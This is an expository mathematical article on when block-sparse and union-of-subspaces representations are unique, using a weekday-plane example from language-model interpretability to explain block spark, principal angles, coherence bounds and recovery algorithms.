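# Uniqueness of block-sparse and union-of-subspaces models for multidimensional features

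## Signals built from subspaces instead of single directions

A sparse model represents a signal as the sum of a few parts chosen from a long list. Usually each part is a single direction, scaled up or down. In a block-sparse model, each part can be any vector in a small subspace, which may be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. Engineers worked out much of the theory in the late 2000s for problems such as recovering a signal that occupies a few unknown frequency bands. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal states of neural networks represent, have since adopted these models because some concepts in language models seem to need a plane rather than the line that older methods look for.

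Uniqueness matters in both fields, but probably more in interpretability, because researchers there have only the data, whereas engineers often know the list of subspaces in advance. If two different lists explain the data equally well, a claim like "this network stores weekdays in this plane" may reflect the fitting method rather than the network.

### Dictionaries, superposition and sparse autoencoders

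At every layer, a language model represents each token of its input (a word or part of one) as an activation, a vector $y$ of $n$ numbers. A dictionary is a matrix $D$ whose columns, called atoms, combine to form such vectors through $y = Dx$, where the entries of $x$ give the amount of each atom. If $D$ has more columns than rows, a signal $y$ that can be written this way can be written in infinitely many ways. Sparsity, the requirement that only a few entries of $x$ are nonzero, narrows the choice.

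A matrix of feature directions can need more columns than rows because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Any two of the directions then have an inner product of −1/2, so a reading of one feature picks up interference from the others, and the arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together.

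A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a dictionary from activations. Its encoder multiplies $y$ by a matrix and sets negative results to zero to produce $x$, and its decoder returns $Dx$. Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared error between $y$ and $Dx$ small, with a penalty that keeps $x$ sparse. The penalty can be the number of nonzero entries, but in practice researchers use something smoother, often the sum of the entries' sizes. Each entry of $x$, called a latent, has one decoder column and therefore one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) point out in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that this design amounts to assuming that features are one-dimensional.

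### A weekday as a point in a plane

Weekdays fit that assumption badly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the seven days in calendar order around a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An idealised version is easy to write down. Take two perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ in activation space, number the days from Monday = 0, and put day $j$ at

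$$\cos(2\pi j/7)\,u_1 + \sin(2\pi j/7)\,u_2 .$$

The first coordinate alone doesn't separate all seven days. It is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A tilted axis would separate all seven, but it would put them out of calendar order. The feature is therefore the whole plane, with each day a point in it, and no single direction in the plane is "the weekday direction".

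Some two-dimensional clouds of points consist of two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. They suggest that the latitude and longitude of places may vary independently. The circle doesn't split in this way, because one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other.

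Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the seven days behave more like separate states arranged in a circle than like points on a continuous ring. The block model used here still applies, because it requires only that the points lie in a plane, and seven points on a circle span a plane just as the whole circle does. The block therefore has dimension two, even though a circle, as a curve, has dimension one.

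### Block-sparse vectors

Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, cut the dictionary into $M$ blocks of $d$ columns each and cut the coefficient vector to match, so that

$$y = D[1]\,x[1] + D[2]\,x[2] + \dots + D[M]\,x[M].$$

Here $D[\ell]$ is an $n \times d$ matrix and $x[\ell]$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A block is a group of atoms that are active together, and we also use the word for the subspace they span. The vector $x$ is block $k$-sparse if $x[\ell]$ is nonzero for at most $k$ values of $\ell$. With $d = 1$ this is ordinary sparsity. In the weekday example, $D[1]$ has the columns $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the coefficient block for Tuesday is $(0.62, 0.78)$, which has two nonzero entries but counts as one nonzero block.

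Block sparsity counts only the active blocks, however many nonzero entries each contains, so a block-sparse vector can be quite dense. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) allows blocks of different lengths and gives an example in which 2 active blocks out of 100 hold 200 of the vector's 298 entries. Conversely, a vector with one nonzero entry in every block may be very sparse entry by entry, but it is not block-sparse because all its blocks are active.

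*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which factors are present in an activation from where the activation lies within each factor. Block sparsity suits the weekday example because it requires sparsity in the choice of factors but not in the position within each one. We have no reason to expect the coordinates within the weekday plane to be sparse, and penalising them would favour days that happen to lie near an axis.

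### One subspace at a time, or several at once

A signal lies in a union of subspaces if it lies in at least one subspace from a list. Classical sampling theory assumed one known subspace. According to *Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces* (2009), Lu and Do extended the sampling problem to a union. A union of subspaces is usually not a subspace itself. For example, the union of the two coordinate axes in the plane contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). Recovering a signal means first finding the right subspace and then finding the signal's position inside it.

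Data can come from $M$ blocks in two ways, which lead to rather different problems. In the first, every signal lies in a single block. Activations would behave like this if each token expressed only a weekday, only a month or only a colour, and a plot of the data would show separate flat sheets through the origin. In the second, every signal is a sum of contributions from up to $k$ blocks. An activation that carries both "Tuesday" and "March" is the sum of a point in the weekday plane and a point in the month plane, and generally lies in neither plane.

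Sums of blocks also form a union of subspaces, but a much larger one. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2008) show that each choice of $k$ blocks gives one subspace, so the union has "$M$ choose $k$" of them, each of dimension up to $kd$. The dimension can be lower because blocks can be redundant together. For example, three different lines in one plane meet only at the origin, but their sum has dimension two. With 1,000 planes and two active at once, there are 499,500 subspaces of dimension at most four. If the 2,000 atoms that span these planes were not grouped and any four could be active, there would be about 665 billion, so knowing the grouping removes nearly all of the candidates.

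The large subspaces also overlap, even when the blocks don't. For example, "weekday plus month" and "weekday plus colour" both contain the weekday plane. If the three planes are linearly independent, the two sums intersect in exactly the weekday plane, and this overlap can help identify it.

Most models of neural activations use sums. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional irreducible features whose subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and Dalili and Mahdavi add a noise term. In the version by Fel and colleagues, each active factor contributes a point on a curved surface inside a small subspace. All three models are hypotheses, and Fel and colleagues explicitly describe theirs as one.

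### Principal angles

"Nearly perpendicular" needs a definition when the objects are planes. Two lines through the origin have one angle between them. Two subspaces of dimension $d$ have $d$ principal angles. Mandolesi (2019), in *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces*, gives a step-by-step description:

1. Find the vector in the first subspace and the vector in the second that make the smallest possible angle. That angle is $\theta_1$.
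2. Within each subspace, keep only the vectors perpendicular to the one just chosen, and find the closest pair again. Their angle is $\theta_2$.
3. Carry on until one subspace has no directions left.

One of Mandolesi's examples has two planes in four-dimensional space. Let $W$ consist of all vectors $(a, b, 0, 0)$, and let $V$ consist of all vectors $(a, b, a, b)$. The vector $(1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ in $V$ makes an angle of 45 degrees with $(1,0,0,0)$ in $W$, which is the smallest angle between any vector in $V$ and any vector in $W$. The remaining perpendicular directions, $(0,1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, also make an angle of 45 degrees, so both principal angles are 45 degrees. A quicker way to compute the angles is to put orthonormal bases of the two planes into the columns of matrices $A$ and $B$. The singular values of $A^\top B$ (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along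 its main axes) are the cosines of the angles. With the vectors above as bases, $A^\top B$ is the identity matrix divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

Two walls of a room that meet in a corner share a vertical line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees, and their second is 90 degrees. The number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection. The smallest angle alone would not distinguish these walls from two copies of the same wall, but the full list of angles describes the relative position completely. According to Mandolesi, a rotation or reflection of the whole space can carry one pair of subspaces onto another pair of the same dimensions exactly when both pairs have the same principal angles.

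The principal angles depend on the planes, not on the atoms chosen to span them. In the example above, the first atom of $V$ has inner products 0.71 and 0 with the two atoms of $W$. If we rotate the axes of $V$ by 45 degrees within the plane, its new first atom has inner products 0.5 and 0.5 (up to sign), but the principal angles stay at 45 degrees. The near-orthogonality condition of Engels and colleagues requires the inner product of any unit vector from one feature's subspace with any unit vector from another's to be at most $\delta$ in absolute value, which means that the cosine of the smallest principal angle is at most $\delta$.

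### Four questions about uniqueness

For single directions, the standard test uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent: every $k$-sparse representation is unique exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$ (block spark, which counts blocks instead of atoms, plays the same part for blocks). That test takes the dictionary as known and concerns the coefficients. With blocks, "unique" can mean at least four things:

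- Given the dictionary, which blocks are active in a signal?
- Given the dictionary, what does each active block contribute?
- Without the dictionary, which subspaces do the data determine?
- Which axes inside a subspace, if any, do the data determine?

Authors divide the problem in different ways. Dalili and Mahdavi, for instance, name the active set and the subspaces as the two things to infer. It helps to keep all four questions separate because their answers can differ, as a very small example shows.

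**Active blocks.** Let $W$ from the previous example be the weekday plane and $V$ the month plane, and add a colour plane $C$ of all vectors $(0, 0, a, b)$. Put Monday at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and April at $(0, 0.71, 0, 0.71)$. A sentence that mentions both gives $y = (1, 0.71, 0, 0.71)$. But $y$ is also the sum of $(1, 0.71, 0, 0)$ from the weekday plane and $(0, 0, 0, 0.71)$ from the colour plane, or of $(1, 0.71, 1, 0.71)$ from the month plane and $(0, 0, -1, 0)$ from the colour plane. All three pairs of blocks can produce $y$, so the active set is not unique for $k = 2$. It is unique for $k = 1$, since the planes meet only at the origin.

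The block model accepts the rival weekday point even though it lies 1.22 from the origin and the real days all lie on a circle of radius 1. A model with the circles built in could reject such false explanations. So when a block model fails to give a unique explanation, the planes alone don't determine the answer, but another reasonable model still might.

Without the colour plane, the split of $y$ is unique, because its last two coordinates can come only from the month plane. They fix the month vector, and the remainder is the weekday vector. But knowing which blocks are active doesn't always determine what each one contributes. In three dimensions, suppose one plane contains all $(a, b, 0)$ and another all $(0, b, c)$. The signal $(1, 2, 1)$ needs both planes, but its middle component, $(0, 2, 0)$, lies on the line they share and can be divided between them in any proportion.

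A contribution here means the vector $D[\ell]\,x[\ell]$, not the coefficients $x[\ell]$. Elhamifar and Vidal distinguish the two because they allow a block to have more atoms than the dimension of the subspace it spans. In face recognition, a block's atoms are photographs of one person. Under a fixed pose and changing light, such photographs span roughly nine dimensions, and a block often contains more than nine of them. Many combinations of photographs then give the same vector, so the person's contribution can be unique even though the coefficients are not.

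Suppose the dictionary is unknown and each activation lies in one of the three planes of the example. Four activations from each plane then determine all three planes, up to order, provided no two of the four are parallel. If any three planes together contain all the data, at least two of the four weekday activations must lie in the same one of them. Two non-parallel vectors determine a plane, so that plane is $W$. The same argument gives $V$ and $C$. But as the Monday-and-April signal showed, knowing the planes isn't enough to decode a mixture of two blocks.

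If every sentence in the data instead mentions both a weekday and a month, both blocks are always active. The activations then spread through all four dimensions, and any two planes that together span the space account for them equally well, so $W$ with $C$ fits as well as $W$ with $V$.

**Axes.** Let $Q$ be a rotation of $d$-dimensional space. Then

$$D[\ell]\,x[\ell] = \bigl(D[\ell]\,Q\bigr)\bigl(Q^\top x[\ell]\bigr),$$

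so a block with turned axes and counter-turned coefficients gives exactly the same vector. If the axes of the weekday plane turn by 30 degrees, Monday's coordinates change from (1, 0) to (0.87, −0.5), and Monday itself hasn't moved. Eldar and Mishali note that any change of basis inside the blocks leaves the pattern of active blocks as it was. Fel and colleagues conclude that the basic unit is the subspace and not any particular basis of it. So even perfect knowledge of the weekday plane leaves its axes open unless some further assumption picks them out. With one-dimensional blocks the issue almost vanishes, because all that remains of $Q$ is a change of sign.

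## When a block-sparse representation is unique

For a given dictionary $D$ whose columns are divided into $M$ blocks of $d$ columns, suppose a block $k$-sparse vector $x$ represents a signal $y$, so that $Dx = y$. Whether another block $k$-sparse vector also represents $y$ depends on which coefficient vectors $D$ maps to zero, because adding a nonzero one of these to $x$ changes the representation but not the signal.

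### The null-space condition

The basic theorem is Proposition 1 of Eldar and Mishali, which Eldar and colleagues restate for blocks of equal length:

*Every block $k$-sparse vector is the only block $k$-sparse explanation of its signal exactly when $Dg \neq 0$ for every nonzero block $2k$-sparse vector $g$.*

He, Liu and Liu (2024) prove both directions in *Group Projected Subspace Pursuit for Block Sparse Signal Reconstruction*. Suppose first that the condition holds and that two block $k$-sparse vectors $x$ and $x'$ give the same signal. Their difference $g = x - x'$ can be nonzero only in blocks where $x$ or $x'$ is nonzero, so it has at most $2k$ nonzero blocks. Since $Dg = Dx - Dx' = 0$, the condition forces $g = 0$, so $x = x'$.

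Now suppose the condition fails, so that $Dg = 0$ for some nonzero $g$ with at most $2k$ active blocks. Split those blocks into two groups of at most $k$. Let $x$ equal $g$ on one group and zero elsewhere, and let $x'$ equal $-g$ on the other group and zero elsewhere. Then $x - x' = g$, so $x$ and $x'$ differ, but $Dx = Dx'$, so the same signal has two block $k$-sparse representations.

The weekday, month and colour planes from the earlier example make this concrete. Write a vector in four dimensions as a pair of two-dimensional vectors. The weekday plane then consists of all $(v, 0)$, the colour plane of all $(0, v)$ and the month plane of all $(v, v)$. For every $v$,

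$$(v, 0) + (0, v) - (v, v) = 0,$$

and no other combination of the three planes cancels. Whenever $v$ is nonzero, this cancellation uses all three blocks. With $k = 1$ the theorem concerns only vectors with at most two active blocks, and $D$ sends none of those to zero (except the zero vector), so one active plane is always identifiable. With $k = 2$ the cancellation counts. It is also where the rival explanations of the Monday-and-April signal came from: add $v$ to the weekday and colour contributions and subtract it from the month contribution. With $v = (0, 0.71)$ the month contribution vanishes and the colour plane takes its place. In fact every nonzero signal in this space has at least two explanations that use at most two of the planes.

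The theorem is a worst-case result, so one bad combination of blocks breaks its condition, even if those blocks never occur together in the data. If only certain sets of blocks can be active, the same proof gives a weaker requirement: for any two allowed sets, the columns of all the blocks in their union must be linearly independent. Suppose that every sentence mentions a weekday and a month and nothing else. The only allowed set is then {weekday, month}, whose four columns are independent, so the split is unique even though the general condition fails for $k = 2$. If some sentences mention only a colour, the split is no longer unique, because $(0, v)$ is also a month vector minus a weekday vector.

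### Block spark and the room it needs

A nonzero block $2k$-sparse vector with $Dg = 0$ exists exactly when some set of $2k$ blocks has linearly dependent columns (assuming there are at least $2k$ blocks). The block spark is the smallest number of blocks for which this happens, so the theorem becomes

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{block spark}(D).$$

If the columns of $D$ are independent, no such number exists and every representation is unique. For $d = 1$ this is the ordinary spark test, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves by the same argument about differences.

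The argument also gives a way to certify an explanation after finding it, whatever method was used. If two different coefficient vectors with $k$ and $k'$ active blocks produce the same signal, their difference has at most $k + k'$ active blocks, so $k + k'$ is at least the block spark. For example, if the block spark is 7 and an explanation uses two blocks, every other explanation needs at least five.

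According to *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), Donoho and Elad coined "spark" in 2003 for a notion that Gorodnitsky and Rao had used in 1997 under a different name. Eldar and Mishali state the block condition without naming the number. The term "block spark" may come from Fardin Afdideh and his co-authors. Afdideh, Phlypo and Jutten worked on conditions of this kind in *Recovery guarantees for mixed norm ℓp1, p2 block sparse representations* (2016), and the online repository for Afdideh's thesis, *Block-sparse models in multi-modality*, is tagged "block-spark". The tag is weak evidence because it doesn't show who used the term first.

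Uniqueness needs room. Any $2k$ blocks contain $2kd$ columns, and these can be independent only if the space has at least that many dimensions, so

$$n \geq 2kd.$$

He and colleagues also derive this bound. Eldar and colleagues mention only the weaker requirement $n > kd$ before they state the theorem. In a space of 768 dimensions, the bound allows at most 192 planes to be active at once. Randomly drawn blocks attain the bound with probability one, so no stronger bound holds in general.

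The bound doesn't limit the number of blocks on the list. For a fixed angle $\varphi$, the vectors $(\cos\varphi\, v, \sin\varphi\, v)$ with $v \in \mathbb{R}^2$ form a plane in four dimensions. Taking $\varphi$ from 0 up to 180 degrees in steps of 0.18 degrees gives 1,000 planes, and any two of them meet only at the origin. If only one plane is active, a nonzero, noise-free signal is therefore always enough to determine which one.

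A noisy signal is another matter, because a vector of length 1 in one of these planes lies only about 0.003 from the next plane. Eldar and Mishali measure this sensitivity with two positive constants that satisfy

$$C_1\|g\|^2 \leq \|Dg\|^2 \leq C_2\|g\|^2$$

for every block $2k$-sparse $g$. Uniqueness guarantees that some positive $C_1$ exists, but it can be tiny. With perpendicular unit axes in each plane and $k = 1$, the largest possible $C_1$ is 0.29 for the weekday, month and colour planes and about 0.000005 for the 1,000 planes. Two explanations whose coefficients are a distance 1 apart therefore give signals at least 0.54 apart in one dictionary and possibly only 0.002 apart in the other. I.e. both dictionaries pass the uniqueness test, but only one of them would be much use with real activations.

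Checking the condition by brute force also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 planes and $k = 2$, it means testing about 41 billion sets of four planes for independence. Coherence tests avoid this by using only pairs of blocks, but they reject some dictionaries that satisfy the condition.

### Unique blocks with ambiguous atoms

The three planes can also be treated as a plain list of six atoms. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The weekday atoms are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the colour atoms are $e_3$ and $e_4$, and the month atoms are $e_1 + e_3$ and $e_2 + e_4$. (Rescaling the month atoms to length 1 changes nothing here.)

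The block spark is 3, because any two planes have four independent columns between them, while six columns in four dimensions must be dependent. The ordinary spark is also 3, because no two atoms are parallel, but $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_1 + e_3$ are dependent. A block spark of 3 is enough to identify one active plane. But a vector in a plane usually needs two atoms, and uniqueness for every pair of atoms requires an ordinary spark above 4. Uniqueness fails for $e_1 + e_3$, which equals the month atom for January and also the sum of a weekday atom and a colour atom.

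One might reply that counting atoms still gives the right answer, because one atom is fewer than two. But this depends on the axes. If the axes of the month plane turn by 30 degrees, the month atoms become $(0.87, 0.5, 0.87, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.87, -0.5, 0.87)$, and

$$e_1 + e_3 = 0.87\,(0.87, 0.5, 0.87, 0.5) - 0.5\,(-0.5, 0.87, -0.5, 0.87).$$

Representing January now takes two month atoms, the same number as the alternative of one weekday atom plus one colour atom. Counting blocks instead of atoms breaks the tie, because the month explanation uses one block and the alternative uses two.

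The ordinary spark depends on the axes chosen in each plane. Every cancellation among the planes has the form $(v,0) + (0,v) - (v,v) = 0$, and representing $v$ takes one atom in a plane that has an axis along $v$ and two atoms in a plane that doesn't. When the axes of all three planes line up, the smallest cancellation uses three atoms. Turning the month axes by 30 degrees raises this to $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. If the colour axes are also turned by 60 degrees, no two planes share an axis and the smallest cancellation uses $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ atoms. The ordinary spark is then 5, so every two-atom representation is unique.

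Changing the axes within the blocks hasn't moved the planes. The block spark is also still 3, because the change doesn't affect a vector's block sparsity, a fact that *Block-Sparsity* (2008) also uses. We can therefore give every block perpendicular unit axes before testing it.

Eldar and Mishali published an example of the same kind, with six columns in four dimensions cut into three blocks of two. Before they rescale the columns to length 1, the signal $(1, 2, 1, 1)$ has two explanations with two atoms each:

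$$(1,2,3,1) + 2\,(0,0,-1,0) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,3,1,1) + (0,-1,0,0).$$

Each of these mixes atoms from different blocks. No two whole blocks are dependent, so a single active block remains identifiable.

The implication between the two tests runs one way. A dependent set of $s$ atoms touches at most $s$ blocks, and a dependent set of $b$ blocks contains $bd$ atoms, so

$$\text{block spark} \leq \text{spark} \leq d \times \text{block spark}.$$

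If the ordinary spark exceeds $2kd$, the block spark must exceed $2k$. Uniqueness for all sets of $kd$ atoms therefore guarantees uniqueness for $k$ blocks, but as these examples show, the converse is false. The block test is easier to pass because it allows linear dependencies among atoms spread over more than $2k$ blocks.

### Blocks with more atoms than dimensions

So far the $d$ columns of a block had to be linearly independent. Otherwise some nonzero $g$ with a single active block would satisfy $Dg = 0$, the block spark would be 1, and the theorem would fail even for $k = 1$. This requirement excludes the face-recognition dictionaries of Elhamifar and Vidal, as well as any block formed by grouping several sparse-autoencoder latents whose directions lie in one plane.

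Linear dependence among the atoms within a block does not by itself make the block's contribution ambiguous. For example, if we add a third atom, $e_1 + e_2$, to the weekday plane, the vector $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ can have the coefficients $(1, 1, 0)$, $(0, 0, 1)$, or, more generally, $(1-t,\, 1-t,\, t)$ for any number $t$. These all give the same weekday vector, so only the coefficients within the block are ambiguous.

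Proposition 2 of Elhamifar and Vidal separates the uniqueness of each block's contribution from the uniqueness of its coefficients. Suppose we keep, from each block, a set of independent columns that still spans the block's subspace, and call the trimmed dictionary $\bar{D}$. The active blocks and their contributions are then unique for every block $k$-sparse signal exactly when $\bar{D}g \neq 0$ for every nonzero block $2k$-sparse $g$. This follows from the basic theorem because each vector in a block's subspace has exactly one set of coefficients in the columns kept from that block, so a contribution is unique in the full dictionary exactly when its coefficients are unique in the trimmed one. Any valid choice of columns gives the same result, since it spans the same subspace.

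An equivalent condition that doesn't mention atoms is that if one vector is taken from each of any $2k$ blocks and the vectors sum to zero, then they are all zero. This version also covers blocks of different dimensions, in which case the ambient dimension must be at least the sum of the $2k$ largest block dimensions.

Elhamifar and Vidal's Corollary 1 restates the uniqueness condition in another way. Choose one nonzero vector from every block and make these vectors the columns of a matrix. The corollary asserts that contributions are unique exactly when this matrix has rank at least $2k$ for every such choice. Uniqueness does imply the rank condition if there are at least $2k$ blocks, but the converse fails when there are more than $2k$. For example, let $k = 2$ and take five lines in four dimensions, along $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_1 + e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$. The matrix always has rank 4, yet $e_1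 + e_2$ can come either from its own line or from the lines along $e_1$ and $e_2$. The rank condition misses this because $e_3$ and $e_4$ raise the rank of the whole matrix without removing the dependence among the other three vectors. A correct version requires nonzero vectors from any $2k$ different blocks to be linearly independent. The error seems harmless for the paper's first recovery result, because its proof uses only the independence of the $k$ active blocks, which follows from the uniqueness of the signal's representation.

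In ordinary sparse models, too, the signal can be unique even when its coefficients are not. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary in the sparse synthesis* (2013) considers a case in which the spark is 2, so the spark test guarantees uniqueness only for the zero vector. All the competing coefficient vectors may still produce the same signal.

He et al. show that coefficients in a redundant block are unique if every block, active or not, has at most $(\text{spark} - 1)/2M$ nonzero coefficients. This condition is very demanding because allowing even one nonzero coefficient per block requires a spark of at least $2M + 1$. Dependent columns have a spark of at most $n + 1$, so the space needs at least twice as many dimensions as there are blocks. For block $k$-sparse vectors, the ordinary spark test is less demanding, with $2k$ in place of $2M$. Both tests require sparsity within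 blocks, which there is no reason to expect in the weekday plane.

### When two blocks share a direction

Elhamifar and Vidal assume throughout that any two subspaces are disjoint, meaning that they meet only at the origin. This assumption is necessary even when $k = 1$, because a nonzero vector that lies in the subspaces of two blocks could come from either one. The same ambiguity remains for larger $k$, since a signal with one active block also has at most $k$ active blocks.

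Pairwise disjointness of the blocks guarantees uniqueness for $k = 1$ but not for larger $k$, as the weekday, month and colour planes show. For $k = 2$, every four blocks must be jointly independent, and checking how pairs of blocks intersect isn't enough to establish this.

The damage from a shared direction is fairly limited when the blocks are otherwise independent. Suppose that perpendicular unit vectors $v$ and $a$ span a weekday plane, that perpendicular unit vectors $v$ and $b$ span a month plane, and that $v$, $a$ and $b$ are independent. One could imagine $v$ as a direction common to all calendar words. A signal from a single plane still identifies its plane unless it lies exactly along $v$. If both planes are active, the signal has the form

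$$y = p\,v + q\,a + r\,b .$$

The number $q$ belongs to the weekday and $r$ to the month. Along $v$, the signal fixes only the total $p$, not how it splits between the two features, as in the earlier example of two planes that share a line. So the signal determines each feature's contribution up to a multiple of $v$, and the ambiguity doesn't affect claims about either feature that don't involve $v$.

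Both obvious repairs have drawbacks. Merging the planes into one three-dimensional block makes the total contribution unique but no longer separates weekdays from months. Making $v$, $a$ and $b$ three separate one-dimensional blocks also restores uniqueness, but then a typical weekday activates two blocks, and no single block contains the weekday circle. This is the wrong description of a feature that doesn't split into independent parts.

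An assumption from outside the block model can reduce the ambiguity. If weekdays and months each lie on a circle of radius 1, $q$ leaves at most two candidates for the weekday's coordinate along $v$, equal in size and opposite in sign, and $r$ does the same for the month's. Usually only one combination of these candidates adds up to $p$. The exception is when the two coordinates are nonzero and sum to zero, because reversing both signs gives the same total.

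## Coherence between subspaces and the algorithms it guarantees

Coherence measures avoid the brute-force search needed to compute the block spark because they compare blocks only in pairs. For 1,000 planes, that is about half a million pairs. If no two blocks come close to sharing a direction, no small set of blocks can be dependent, and two fairly simple algorithms are guaranteed to find the active blocks. However, these guarantees usually hold only for much smaller $k$ than the uniqueness theorem allows.

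### Measures of overlap

The coherence $\mu$ of an ordinary dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, all scaled to length 1. For blocks, Eldar and colleagues separate the overlap between blocks from the overlap inside them. Their block coherence is

$$\mu_B = \max_{\ell \neq r}\ \frac{1}{d}\,\sigma_{\max}\bigl(D[\ell]^\top D[r]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The factor $1/d$ ensures that $\mu_B$ never exceeds $\mu$. Their sub-coherence $\nu$ is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms of the same block, so it is zero when every block has perpendicular axes.

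Elhamifar and Vidal use the mutual subspace coherence $\mu_S$, the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the subspaces spanned by any two blocks. It also applies to blocks with more atoms than the dimension of their span. If the atoms of every block are orthonormal, then $\mu_B = \mu_S/d$.

In the three-plane example, the month plane makes angles of 45 degrees with the weekday and colour planes, which are perpendicular to each other, so $\mu_S = 0.707$. If the atoms within each plane are perpendicular unit vectors, $\mu_B = 0.354$ and $\nu = 0$. Replacing the second weekday atom with $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ leaves the plane and $\mu_S$ unchanged but raises $\nu$ to 0.6 and $\mu_B$ to 0.447.

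A short argument connects $\mu_S$ to the block spark. Suppose vectors $s_1, \dots, s_b$ from $b$ different blocks sum to zero, and let $s_1$ be the longest. Then

$$\|s_1\|^2 = -\sum_{j \geq 2} s_1^\top s_j \leq (b-1)\,\mu_S\,\|s_1\|^2 ,$$

so either all the vectors are zero or $b \geq 1 + 1/\mu_S$. The block spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu_S$, and every block $k$-sparse representation is unique if $(2k-1)\mu_S < 1$. For the three planes the bound is 2.41. Since the block spark is a whole number, it must be at least 3, which is its true value.

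### Minimising the sum of block norms

Finding the representation with the fewest active blocks is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Eldar and Mishali replace the number of active blocks by the sum of their lengths:

$$\min_x \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \|x[\ell]\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Dx = y .$$

This is a convex problem, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global one. In practice one assigns each block a number $t_\ell$, requires $t_\ell \geq \|x[\ell]\|_2$, and minimises the sum of the $t_\ell$ with standard software. The Euclidean norm doesn't depend on direction within a block, so a weekday adds the same amount to the sum whether or not it lies near an axis.

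A vector of length 1 in the month plane has the form $(v,v)/\sqrt{2}$ with $\|v\| = 1$. Representing it with the month plane alone gives an objective value of 1. Using the weekday and colour planes instead gives $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$, and any mixture of the two representations gives a value in between. The program therefore returns only the month block.

The program does worse on the Monday-and-April signal, which has several two-block explanations. The objective is 2 for the intended explanation and 1.93 for the one with a weekday and a colour, but its minimum is about 1.85, at a solution that uses all three planes. So when the uniqueness condition fails, the program may return none of the block 2-sparse answers.

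The program can also recover the right vector when the block-sparse solution isn't unique. Eldar and Mishali test it on the six-column matrix described earlier, with the coefficient vector $(0, 0, 1, -1, -1, 0.1)$ in blocks of two. The block program recovers this vector and ordinary minimisation of $\sum|x_i|$ doesn't. The vector isn't the only block-sparse answer, although they call it unique. It has two active blocks, and any two blocks of this matrix span all four dimensions, so each of the other two pairs can also represent the signal. The program returns this vector because it has the smallest sum of block norms.

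With noise, $Dx$ shouldn't match $y$ exactly. The usual version, called the group lasso, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Dx\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\|x[\ell]\|_2 ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ switches off more blocks.

Elhamifar and Vidal also study a program that penalises the norm of each block's contribution, $\|D[\ell]x[\ell]\|_2$, instead of the norm of its coefficients. It gives the same answer as running the original program on orthonormal bases, because in an orthonormal basis a contribution and its coefficients have the same norm. Badly chosen atoms therefore don't affect the penalty.

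### Choosing one block at a time

Block orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative. It starts with the residual $r = y$ and repeats three steps:

1. For every block, compute $\|D[\ell]^\top r\|_2$ and choose the block with the largest value. With orthonormal axes this is the length of the residual's projection onto the block.
2. Fit $y$ by least squares using all the blocks chosen so far.
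3. Set $r$ to the part of $y$ that the fit leaves unexplained, and stop if it is zero or small enough.

For the month vector above, the projections onto the weekday, month and colour planes have lengths 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so the algorithm chooses the month plane and stops. For the Monday-and-April signal, the projections onto the weekday and month planes tie at 1.22. If the algorithm chooses the weekday plane, the residual is $(0, 0, 0, 0.71)$, which lies in the colour plane. The algorithm then chooses the colour plane, and April does not appear in the result.

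Eldar and colleagues also analyse a cheaper version, block matching pursuit, for orthonormal blocks. It skips the refit and just subtracts the residual's projection onto the chosen block. Under the same coherence condition it always picks a correct block, but it may have to return to the same blocks many times. Each step multiplies the squared length of the residual by at most

$$1 - \frac{1-(k-1)\,d\mu_B}{k}.$$

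With $k = 16$ and $d\mu_B = 1/32$, the bound guarantees only about a 3.3% reduction in the squared residual per step, so 205 steps are needed to guarantee a thousandfold reduction. The version with refitting finishes in at most 16 steps.

### The coherence guarantee

Eldar and colleagues prove that both the mixed-norm program and block orthogonal matching pursuit recover every block $k$-sparse vector if

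$$kd < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_B} + d - (d-1)\frac{\nu}{\mu_B}\right).$$

An equivalent form that is easier to read is

$$(2k-1)\,d\mu_B < 1 - (d-1)\,\nu .$$

Overlap between blocks uses up the left side, and overlap inside blocks shrinks the right side. With four atoms per block, a sub-coherence of 1/3 already removes the guarantee completely. With orthonormal blocks, $\nu = 0$ and the condition becomes

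$$(2k-1)\,\mu_S < 1 .$$

This is the condition that gave uniqueness above, so whenever it establishes uniqueness, both algorithms work too.

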